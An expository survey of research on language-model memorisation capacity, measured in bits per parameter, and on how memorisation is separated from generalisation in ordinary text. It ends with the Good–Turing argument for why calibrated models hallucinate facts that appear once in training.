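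Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average estimate of what the model stored by only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The counting argument would allow 16 or 32 bits per parameter, but ordinary training, unlike the construction of Vardi and colleagues, does not pack data into the last digits of each weight.

On real text the saved bits no longer measure memorisation, because a model can partly predict a passage it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore separate unintended memorisation, the information a model holds about its particular training passages, from the information it holds about the process that generates text. They estimate unintended memorisation by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the text. As the training set grew, unintended memorisation rose until it filled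 the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to generalise. They suggest that a model with spare capacity can reduce its training loss by storing individual passages, whereas a full model can reduce it further only by using patterns that many passages share. Random strings share no patterns, so the total memorised from them stays at the plateau.

### Invented people

An earlier estimate came from invented facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of people who do not exist, with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." A program draws each person's details at random from fixed lists:

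| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

The total is about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of data and gives this figure.

Allen-Zhu and Li also count partial knowledge. If a model's average loss on a detail is p, in natural logarithms, its uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among e^p equally likely candidates. They credit the model with log₂(D/e^p) bits for a detail with D possible values. For example, a model that gives the right university a probability of one quarter has in effect narrowed 300 candidates to four, so it is credited with 6.2 of the 8.2 bits needed to identify the university.

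*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024) found that well-trained models store about 2 bits per parameter, even after each weight is rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. The estimate depends on repetition, since models that saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 stored only about 1 bit per parameter. A later part of the series (2025) uses this capacity test to compare network designs, on the grounds that capacity does not depend heavily on the format of the facts.

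### Which parameters hold the facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used even simpler facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, capital of, France. Every subject had one random object for each of three relations. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only one layer. For each number of facts, they searched for the smallest width (the number of values the model uses to represent each token) at which it could learn all of them perfectly.

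One study reports that capacity grows exponentially with width, whereas earlier studies had found that the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. The results differ because the studies count different parameters. In this study's data, every entity is a separate token, and the model has a table with one row of weights per token, so adding facts also adds weights.

| Facts | Bits in the facts | Width needed | Weights in the token table | Other weights | Bits per weight, without the table | Bits per weight, all weights |
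|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 442 | 4 | 132 | 252 | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| 780 | 6,257 | 9 | 2,367 | 1,107 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 12,480 | 150,000 | 16 | 66,600 | 3,312 | 45.3 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 700,000 | 19 | 316,200 | 4,617 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

In the last row, the 4,617 weights outside the token table could not hold 700,000 bits even at 32 bits each, so most of the information must be in the token table. Basareh and colleagues count every weight and find that capacity levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the figure from the biographies.

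A constant capacity per weight also explains why the width grows so slowly. Each new entity adds one row to the table and three facts. With n entities, those facts contain 3 log₂n bits, so at 2.2 bits per weight the row needs about 3 log₂n / 2.2 weights. For 16,640 entities this gives 19, the measured width. The number of facts the model can store grows exponentially with width only because the table grows along with the facts.

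Two further experiments support this reading. In one, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 and raised the number of relations from 1 to 96. This removed most of the token table's rows, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. In the other, they kept the width at 8 and added layers, and the largest set of facts the model could learn rose from 730 with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen. They describe this growth as less than proportional. When every weight is counted, however, both experiments give between about 1.8 and 2.4 bits per parameter.

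The results depended heavily on the training procedure. Basareh and colleagues used up to 40,000 passes through the data and tuned several training settings for each dataset size. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of weights outside the token table had to grow faster than the number of facts. Training on random batches also increased the width needed, because an unlucky batch could undo earlier progress. Basareh and colleagues point out that Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so each example appeared less often as the dataset grew. A plateau in memorisation can therefore reflect limits of both the training and the network.

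*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the procedure of Morris and colleagues but used random labels and very small transformers, the smallest of which stored about 4,900 bits. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter. Proportional growth seems to hold more generally than any particular number of bits per parameter.

### How weights can hold a random table

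Small networks can show how weights store associations that follow no rule. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes a network that learns a square table of random zeros and ones. The network receives a row number and a column number and has to return the entry where they meet. Each row could stand for a person and each column for a yes-or-no question about them.

Each neuron in the middle layer has one weight for every row and one for every column. It adds the weight of the given row to that of the given column, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If the weights are all 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when both the row and the column have weight 1, and 0 otherwise. In the example below, neuron A has weight 1 for rows 1 and 3 and for columns 1 and 3. Neuron B has weight 1 for rows 1 and 2 and for column 2. Adding the outputs of the two neurons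 gives the whole table.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 (from A) | 1 (from B) | 1 (from A) |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 (from B) | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 (from A) | 0 | 1 (from A) |

Each entry depends on several weights, and neuron A's weight for row 1 helps to produce two entries. In this tiny case the network has more weights than the table has entries. Larger trained networks need fewer parameters than entries because they use fractional weights and let some neurons subtract from others. They learned the table perfectly once they had about one parameter for every two entries, or 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a table of 100 rows and 100 columns would need about 5,000 parameters. The report's best hand-built solution reached only 1.58 bits per parameter, and how the trained networks exceed this remains unexplained.

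Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, extend the counting argument to models that give probabilities instead of definite answers. If a model has a low loss on a question, its predictions must contain information about the answer. When the answers are independent, the information about each one adds up, and the total cannot exceed the number of bits in the model. Their bound includes both the information needed to match answers to subjects and the information needed to know which answers are possible for each relation, such as which names are cities.

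### How many facts a model could hold

These are the estimates so far:

| Source | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *How much do language models memorize?* | Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.51 |
| *How much do language models memorize?* | Random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.83 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | about 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, all recalled | up to 2.2 |
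| *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* | Random table of zeros and ones | about 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels, very small models | 0.78 |

Differences in method could explain part of the spread. Morris and colleagues count every bit saved, including partial knowledge of strings the model cannot reproduce, whereas Basareh and colleagues require the model to get every fact right.

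A model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, can store about 446 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. An arbitrary nine-digit number takes about 30 bits, so the model could hold about 15 million facts of that size. At 2 bits per parameter it could hold about 8 million, and at 0.78 about 3 million.

The figure of 15 million is an upper limit for a model trained in the ordinary way. The models in these experiments used all their parameters for storage, but a language model also has to learn grammar, word meanings and much else. They were also trained on each item many times, usually in the same form, whereas a fact in ordinary text may appear once or twice. A model that has stored a random string needs only to continue it, while a useful fact has to be recalled in response to differently worded questions. But the limit applies only to facts that take 30 bits. If other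 knowledge narrows the answer down to eight candidates, the fact takes three bits, and a model can store ten times as many.

### Training on fewer facts to store more

A model may also store fewer facts than its capacity allows. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) use the number of bits in the training facts and the number the model can hold to set a limit on the share of facts the model can get right. They show that accuracy falls below this limit whenever the training facts contain more information than the model can hold.

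A model that cannot store every fact in its training data may learn a little about each and recall almost none. Suppose that 1,000 facts each have 1,024 equally likely answers, so that storing one takes 10 bits, and that the model can store 1,000 bits. It could store 100 facts completely and get about 101 right, including one lucky guess. It could instead store one bit about every fact, leaving 512 possible answers for each, and get only about two right. Training minimises the average number of bits still needed to specify the answers, which is 9 bits per fact in both cases, so the training objective does not favour the first solution. If the training data contained only 100 of the facts, the model could reduce its loss to zero by storing them all completely.

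Ye and colleagues find that accuracy falls further when some facts appear much more often than others, for example when frequencies follow a power law. This is probably partly because the rarer facts are repeated too few times. Suppose that a training set presents a million facts an average of 100 times each, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. The most common fact appears about 7 million times and the rarest about 7 times. Some 93 per cent of the facts appear fewer than 100 times, which was too few to reach full capacity in the biography experiments. Basareh and colleagues found that capacity grew in much the same way with Zipf frequencies as with equal ones. But in their experiments even the rarest fact appeared once in every training step, up to 40,000 times in all. They also measured the smallest model that could learn all the facts, so the facts never exceeded its capacity.

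The remedy that Ye and colleagues propose is to select training data by the model's own training loss. The selection limits the number of different facts and makes their frequencies more equal. According to the plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, a loss-based rule can pick out facts that take up space without being learnable. The method skips these facts and gives more weight to rarer ones that the model can still learn. Ye and colleagues tested it in two settings:

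- On partly synthetic datasets with unpredictable facts, the selection raised accuracy to the capacity limit.
- On Wikipedia text with annotated facts, they trained a model with 110 million parameters from scratch. It memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as the same model with standard training, and did as well as a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data. The summary adds that the selection did not harm the model's general language abilities.

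The comparison with the larger model suggests that neither standard training run was close to capacity. If storage space had been the only limit, the larger model should have held roughly ten times as many facts as the smaller one, but it held only about 1.3 times as many. The training probably caused this shortfall, for example by repeating rare facts too few times. Much of the gain from selection may therefore come from using the training time better.

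The number of facts a model knows also differs from its accuracy on new questions. Feldman's theory weights each rare case by how often it will come up. If people asked about the million Zipf-distributed facts in proportion to their frequency, a model that knew only the most common 10 per cent would answer 84 per cent of questions. A method that replaces common facts with a larger number of rare ones can therefore increase the number of facts a model knows while lowering its accuracy. Selecting training examples most clearly helps when it removes unnecessary repetitions of common facts without causing the model to forget them.

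### Facts that share space with rules

Random data cannot show how a model divides its space between arbitrary facts and general knowledge. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this division mathematically. It begins with a world that contains only random facts, where a small random subset of many plausible claims is true. The model sees all the true claims in training, and then has to accept them and reject the false ones.

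If the model accepts every true claim and holds b bits of information per fact, it must also accept at least a fraction 2^(−b) of false claims. In the earlier example, 446 million bits spread over 15 million facts gives about 30 bits per fact, so the model could accept as few as one false claim in a billion. Spread over 150 million facts, the same model has only 3 bits for each and must accept at least about one false claim in eight. A stricter acceptance threshold reduces this fraction only by also rejecting true claims.

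Xu and colleagues then add rules that imply some of the facts. They divide a model's information about its data into three parts: the rules, the facts that the rules do not imply, and a record of which examples were in the training set. When all three share a fixed number of bits, learning more complicated rules leaves less room for facts. If the rules took 100 million of the 446 million bits, the model would have room for about 11.5 million facts of 30 bits instead of 15 million. In their experiments on relations between entities, training on additional facts that followed from a rule did not always make models better at telling true arbitrary facts from false ones. More complex rules could require larger models, and larger models reduced the conflict between learning rules and storing facts.

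Rules can also save space, because a model that has learned one no longer needs to store the facts that follow from it. Basareh and colleagues tested this with relations that run both ways, such as "sibling of", where half of the facts follow from the other half. They also tested two-step relations, such as "grandmother of", which a model can work out from "mother of" and "parent of". With full tuning, models learned these datasets with a smaller width than they needed for random datasets of the same size. When only the learning rate and batch size were tuned, they needed the same width as for random facts, so the rules saved no space.

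## How ordinary text differs from a memorisation task

Researchers who train models on random strings or invented biographies choose data in which no item helps to predict another. In most ordinary text, items do help to predict one another. In both cases the training task is classification, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the label. Each token in the vocabulary is a class, so there are often 50,000 to 100,000 classes, and an article of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 labelled examples.

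If all the tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 were equally likely, each label would take 16.6 bits. In real text, the number of bits varies from word to word. The table shows this for the sentence "Last but not least, Haddad has moved to Paris, the capital of France, and her new number is 7350 4128." Its probabilities are invented, for a model that has never seen the sentence and predicts each part from everything before it.

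| Part of the sentence | Main source of predictability | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Few clues at the start | 1 in 512 | 9.0 |
| but not least, | Common phrase | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Haddad | Frequency of surnames | 1 in 4,096 | 12.0 |
| has moved to | Grammar | 1 in 128 | 7.0 |
| Paris, | Limited set of likely places | 1 in 32 | 5.0 |
| the capital of | Grammar and topic | 1 in 64 | 6.0 |
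| France, | Well-known fact | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| and her new number is | Grammar and topic | 1 in 256 | 8.0 |
| 7350 4128 | None | 1 in 100 million | 26.6 |

The 18 words take 48 bits to encode, compared with about 300 for 18 tokens picked at random. The eight digits take as many bits as any other eight random digits. The model can infer "France" from thousands of other passages, but no other passage helps it predict Haddad's number. Most words lie between these extremes. "Paris" takes five bits because the earlier words narrow the choice without determining it.

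Text also differs from Feldman's basic model, in which every input has one correct label. The words "Haddad has moved to" could continue in many ways, and perfect knowledge of English would not reveal which one the writer chose. Even the best possible model can therefore have a loss of several bits on many words in new text.

### How many bits English needs

In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a game in which people saw part of a passage and guessed the next character. His estimate was about one bit per character. Each character would take 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, and accounting for letter frequencies reduces this only to about 4. Most of the saving is therefore redundancy in the sense of bits saved by joint coding, since earlier characters help to predict later ones. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models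 and the entropy of English* that researchers now train language models to play essentially the same game.

Arithmetic coding turns a language model's probabilities into a compressed file:

1. The coder takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
2. It keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, then divides that slice in the same way for the next token.
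3. After the last token, it writes down a number that lies inside the remaining slice.

The width of the final slice is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so the number that identifies the slice needs about Σ log₂(1/p) bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that how well the method compresses therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

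The first results with large language models came in 2023. *LLMZip* reported 0.709 bits per character for a sample of English, using LLaMA-7B. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on text also compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their raw size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG.

*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) compares current compressors on enwik8, a standard test file made up of the first 100 million bytes of a March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia (Mahoney, 2006, *About the Test Data*). A byte holds one ordinary character, and random bytes would still take 8 bits each after compression.

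| Compressor | How it predicts | Model weights | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Finds strings that occurred shortly before | None | 2.92 |
| xz | Finds repeated strings | None | 1.99 |
| CMIX | Combines over 2,000 small models that learn from the file itself | None supplied separately | 1.17 |
| ts_zip | Language model with 169 million parameters | 169 MB | 1.11 |
| FineZip | Language model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 1.02 |
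| Nacrith | Language model with 135 million parameters, plus small predictors | 500 MB | 0.94 |

The figures for the last three leave out the pretrained weights. Nacrith shrinks the 100 MB file to 11.7 MB, but the receiver also needs 500 MB of weights. That makes it impractical for storing one file, but the figure is still a reasonable measure of redundancy because it shows how far knowledge of other text helps to predict a passage. It would mislead only if the model had memorised these Wikipedia pages in training. Memorisation probably plays a small part, since CMIX starts with no knowledge of English and still reaches 1.17 bits per byte. On one document published after its language model's training cutoff, Nacrith needed only 0.72 bits per byte.

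*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives the entropy of English as about 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token, which is less than a quarter of the entropy of a token chosen at random from 100,000.

### What makes text predictable

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) measures how much grammar contributes in an artificial language simple enough for this to be calculated. The language has 60 words in six groups of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of five groups in a fixed order, and a word from the sixth group at either the start or the end. Without the grammar, a sentence takes 6 log₂60 ≈ 35.4 bits. With it, a sentence takes 1 + 6 log₂10 ≈ 20.9 bits, one for the position of the sixth group's word and about 3.3 for each choice of word. Grammar saves 14.5 bits, which is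 the most that any knowledge of the language can save on a new sentence.

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on half of all the possible sentences. Early in training, the loss on seen and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits per sentence. The smallest model stayed there, but the largest then reduced its loss on seen sentences further while its loss on unseen ones rose. Even a model that had memorised exactly which half it had seen could lower its loss by only one more bit on each of those sentences. The models went through the training data 128 times with no regularisation, so the result shows what prolonged training on a small dataset can do.

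A text's topic helps predict its words over longer distances than grammar does. Using four open language models, Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss per character on web pages and Wikipedia articles keeps falling until the model has read about 10,000 characters. One explanation they consider is that all the words on a page depend on something they share, such as a subject, which the model identifies more precisely as it reads. As the context grows, the model predicts a rising share of tokens with near certainty. This accounts for about half of the fall in loss, and the rest comes from slightly better predictions of the other tokens. Poems have a higher loss than the other kinds of text, and their loss seems to level off.

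The models may have trained on some of these texts, so memorisation could explain part of the decline and of the difference between genres. But Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters without using a model, and found weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart.

Documents overlap partly because they repeat the same facts. In WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, "United States of America" appears about 500 times. News sites paraphrase one another's reports or print the same agency story, and many web pages fill in a template. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that about 38,000 of 2.01 million news articles closely matched at least one other. They also found reports on share options that differed in little more than the company, the date and the prices.

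### Comparing models trained with and without a passage

A language model can reproduce a passage because it has stored the passage or because it can infer it. To separate the two, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues introduced counterfactual memorisation, which is Feldman's memorisation value with the probability of a label replaced by accuracy on a passage. Accuracy is the share of the passage's tokens that the model's top prediction gets right, given the true text before each token. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. On each collection they trained 400 models with 112 million parameters each, giving every model a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not.

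On news, the models predicted 47.6 per cent of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1 per cent in new ones. The difference gives an average memorisation value of about 0.17 per article, and the average was almost the same in the other two collections. Most articles were close to the average: 85 per cent never exceeded 0.2 during training, and only 0.5 per cent always stayed below 0.1. These models went through their data 60 times and began to do worse on new text after about five passes, so the values are probably higher than in large models that see most documents only a few times.

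The kind of text made a large difference.

| News example | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|
| Report printed entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| Recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Story about a student's suspension from school | 0.28 |
| Template report on share options | 0.04 |

Some of the hardest documents, such as badly formatted text, also had low values, because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly.

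Among the articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower values (a correlation of −0.39). The reason is that a model in this experiment could have trained on a near-duplicate of an article even if it had not trained on the article itself. The chance of this was 25 per cent for an article with one near-duplicate and 90 per cent for an article with eight. Studies that count only word-for-word output find the opposite, since models reproduce text more readily when it occurs often.

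Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues also measured how much each training document improved predictions on new documents. The strongest effects came from near-copies, such as the same page under a slightly different web address, and moderate effects often came from separate reports of the same event. Documents with memorisation values above 0.4 had less influence, perhaps because many of them were low-quality text that did not help predict other documents. As in the CIFAR-100 experiments, memorising a rare item helped mainly with close matches. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues suspect that larger models would show effects between documents that share meaning but not wording.

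### Comparing seen and unseen passages

Training hundreds of copies of the largest models is too expensive, so researchers need a test that works on one finished model. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares passages from the training data with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. The model's success on the unseen passages shows how often it reproduces text by prediction alone.

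The test used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. The 5,000 seen passages came from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and the 5,000 unseen passages came from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it word for word, always choosing the most likely next token.

| Length of the ending | Seen passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from unseen passages |
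|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive rate is close to the share of unseen passages that the model reproduced. It also counts the passage being tested as a match, so one match among the 5,000 unseen passages gives a rate of 0.04 per cent. The model reproduced unseen 10-token endings about 24 per cent as often as seen ones, so a study of training passages alone would have overestimated memorisation. This overestimate nearly disappears at 50 tokens. A model that predicted each token correctly two times in three, independently, would reproduce 1.7 per cent of 10-token endings but only about two in a billion 50-token endings. Cooper and colleagues traced the only unseen 50-token match to text that was in the training data after all.

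An exact match is a crude measure, so they also calculated the probability the model gave each ending. They set a threshold that only about 0.1 per cent of unseen endings exceeded. With this 0.1 per cent subtracted, 2.6 per cent of the seen 50-token endings passed, compared with 1.1 per cent of the 10-token ones. Short endings give weaker evidence because the model also gives some unseen ones a probability close to 1, so the threshold has to be very high.

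For whole books they used Llama 3.1 70B and compared each book in its training data with a later book by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, they set the threshold at the highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token stretch of the later book. Memorisation of ordinary prose varied widely between books, with stretches above the threshold covering 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

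The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of 10⁻²¹, or about 1.4 bits per token. A stretch that averages 1.3 bits per token therefore counts as memorised, even though nobody could get the model to produce it by repeated sampling. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word.

### Allowing for common phrases

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* offers another test for a single model. If a training document contains "The murder was committed by John Doe", a model may complete the sentence correctly only because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. The metric therefore compares the probability of an ending after its original opening with its average probability after thousands of openings drawn at random from the training data. An ending counts as memorised only if the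 first probability is high and many times larger than the second.

In tests on the largest OPT and LLaMA models, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that met the first condition for memorisation failed the second. The failure rate was highest for endings made up of four-token names, and it was still around 40 per cent among 1,000 sequences that each occurred only once in the training data. A unique passage can therefore have a common ending.

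These percentages are not comparable with the 24 per cent that Cooper and colleagues found, because the two tests use different passages and standards of proof. The metric can also be high when a model has inferred an ending rather than memorised it, a problem that a matched comparison avoids. If a passage opens with "41, 42, 43", a model will continue with "44, 45, 46" whether or not it has seen the passage, and the ratio will be high because that ending is rare after random openings. In a check on 50 WikiText passages, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which is good enough for ranking passages but not for measuring how much of a corpus a model has stored.

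### Which text models memorise

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted memorised text by why a model might be able to reproduce it. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Recitation covers sequences with at least six duplicates in the training corpus. Typical examples are software licences, religious texts and standard website code. Reconstruction covers sequences that repeat a short pattern or count upwards, which a model can continue without having stored them. Recollection covers all other memorised sequences.

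Recitation accounted for most of the reproduced sequences at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49 per cent of reproduced sequences in the smallest model to 11.34 per cent in the largest. In the prior-aware study, by contrast, the share of genuinely memorised sequences generally fell as models grew, but that study used different categories. Much of the recollected text was legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models had learned small differences between versions of a familiar passage. Such a sequence is rare in its exact form, but most of its words also appear in other versions. Larger models may therefore reproduce more sequences that are rare as wholes while inferring more of each one.

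A later study tried to measure the effect of redundancy directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, tested Pythia models on about 10,000 sequences and reported that 79 per cent of the memorised ones had low redundancy. The direction of this result is doubtful. They define redundancy as

1 − (1/log₂V) Σ p log₂p

where V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the frequency of each token. Since log₂p is never positive, the formula as printed rises with entropy, so the least repetitive text gets the highest score. The averages they report, between 4.0 and 4.45, fit neither this formula nor a scale from 0 to 1. They would fit the entropy in bits of a 32-token prompt, which can be at most 5. If that is what the figures are, the "low-redundancy" sequences are the most repetitive ones. The abstract adds to the confusion by concluding that more redundant content is easier to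 memorise.

Their other main finding does not depend on this definition. When they replaced 30 of the 32 tokens in the prompt, the largest model's score for overlap with the true continuation fell by 0.6 for memorised sequences and by 0.01 for the others. Recall therefore depended on the prompt, but the other sequences' scores were already low and could not have fallen much.

### The long tail of text

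Ordinary text also contains memorisation tasks. In WikiText, for example, the name "Starlicide" appears only once. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so any large collection has many names, numbers and events that it mentions only once or twice. In the sentence about Haddad, the number takes up eight of about a hundred characters but more than a third of the bits. Feldman's argument applies to such details if later text refers to them.

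Ordinary text differs from a directory of phone numbers in the proportion that a model has to memorise. Almost every 50-token passage is unique, so nearly all text consists of singletons at the level of whole passages. But a model can infer much of each passage's tokens from other passages, and only a small part has to be stored. In a classification task with random labels, no label can be inferred from other examples.

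Fine-tuning can change the proportion of the loss that a model can reduce only by memorising. Suppose a company takes a model trained on ordinary text and trains it further on 2,000 records such as "Haddad's extension is 5128", with the extensions assigned at random. The model soon learns the wording of the records, which then adds almost nothing to the loss. Once the name is given, the only loss left is the 13.3 bits for each extension, and the model can reduce it only by storing the number. The task has become a memorisation task, even though the records are in English and the model had already learned from other text.

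Storing all 2,000 extensions takes about 26,600 bits, or about 7,400 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter measured with random strings. A model with billions of parameters has far more capacity than that, so its loss on the training records can fall almost to zero. But its average loss on a new employee's extension cannot fall below 13.3 bits, and will be higher if the model becomes confident in wrong numbers.

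## Facts that appear once in the training text of language models

A language model cannot work out a person's birthday or the year of a little-known paper from other facts, just as a model trained on a company's records cannot work out a new employee's telephone extension. Other people's birthdays don't help to predict one, so storing each takes about 8.5 bits. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Their frequency depends partly on how many facts the training text leaves out, which researchers can estimate by counting the facts that appear in it only once.

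### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose that someone has read n statements of fact and wants to know the chance that the next one will be new. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, is the share of the n statements that occurred exactly once. To see why it works, take one statement out at random and ask whether it would be new to someone who had read only the others. It would be new exactly when it was a singleton. The singleton share therefore measures how often a statement is new after n − 1 others, and one more statement barely changes that. If statement i has probability pᵢ, the two averages are

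expected share seen once = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

chance that the next statement is new = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

and they differ by at most 1/n. In Feldman's Zipf example, both were 17 per cent.

Suppose a town newspaper prints birthdays, and the mayor gets 30 per cent of the mentions, a footballer 20 per cent, and ten other residents 5 per cent each. In a sample of ten mentions, the mayor appears four times, the footballer twice and four residents once each. Dividing those four residents by the ten mentions gives an estimate of 40 per cent for the chance that the next mention is of someone new. The true chance is 30 per cent, because six residents have not yet appeared. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, the estimate is 35.4 per cent and the true chance is 32.9 per cent.

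Larger samples give much better estimates. Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee that, for any distribution, the error from n statements is at most 1/n + 2.42 √(ln 400 / n) with 99 per cent probability. This bound is too large to be useful for ten statements, but for a million it is about 0.6 percentage points.

### Why a calibrated model makes up facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to find the lowest rate of false statements a calibrated language model can achieve, even if its training text contains no errors. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text, on average.

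Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthdays mentioned in new text belong to people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated model will mention such birthdays about as often, but it has only one chance in 365 of picking the right date, so about 19.9 per cent of its birthday statements will be false. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text will have appeared exactly once.

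A model may have memorised every singleton (a fact that appears once in its training text) and so get them all right. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the text.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, such as the 365 dates in a year. Their proof uses the model to classify answers as valid or invalid. In the dates example, it accepts any date to which the model gives a probability above 1/364.

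1. Take a question that the training text never answered, and suppose that the test accepts a share f of the dates. It then wrongly accepts about a share f of the false dates, and wrongly rejects the true date with probability 1 − f. These two error rates add up to 1, whatever f is.
2. The model generates each accepted false date with a probability above 1/364. Together, these dates make up at least a share f of its answers.
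3. True answers that the test rejects make up some share of real text. A calibrated model must generate low-probability answers about as often. Nearly all of these are false, because each question has only two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know".

Adding the two kinds of false answer gives an error rate at least as high as the share of text that answers questions missing from the training set, apart from some small terms. In terms of the singleton rate s, with 364 wrong answers per question and N training examples, the result is

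error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with 99 per cent probability, where δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20 per cent, N is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18.9 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most about 20.0 per cent, so the bound is nearly exact. With only a million examples, it guarantees an error rate of just 7.7 per cent.

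Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little total probability to the answers above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor to raise them would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the loss changes when this adjustment begins, so a sufficiently flexible model has δ close to zero once training reaches a minimum of the loss.

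The other assumptions, which concern the facts, are that no pattern connects one answer with another and that false statements far outnumber true ones. The 2023 version also assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that no unseen claim is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) adds further lower bounds and separates the conclusion that a calibrated model must make some false statements from the stronger conclusion about how many it must make.

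One objection is that hardly any fact appears only once on the whole web. Kalai and Vempala reply that developers remove duplicates from training text, and that under power laws the share of items seen once often stays constant as a collection grows. They add that the singleton rate does not explain why models invent references, since most published articles appear in many reference lists, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

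### Abstaining and test scores

A model can avoid all these errors if it gives up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

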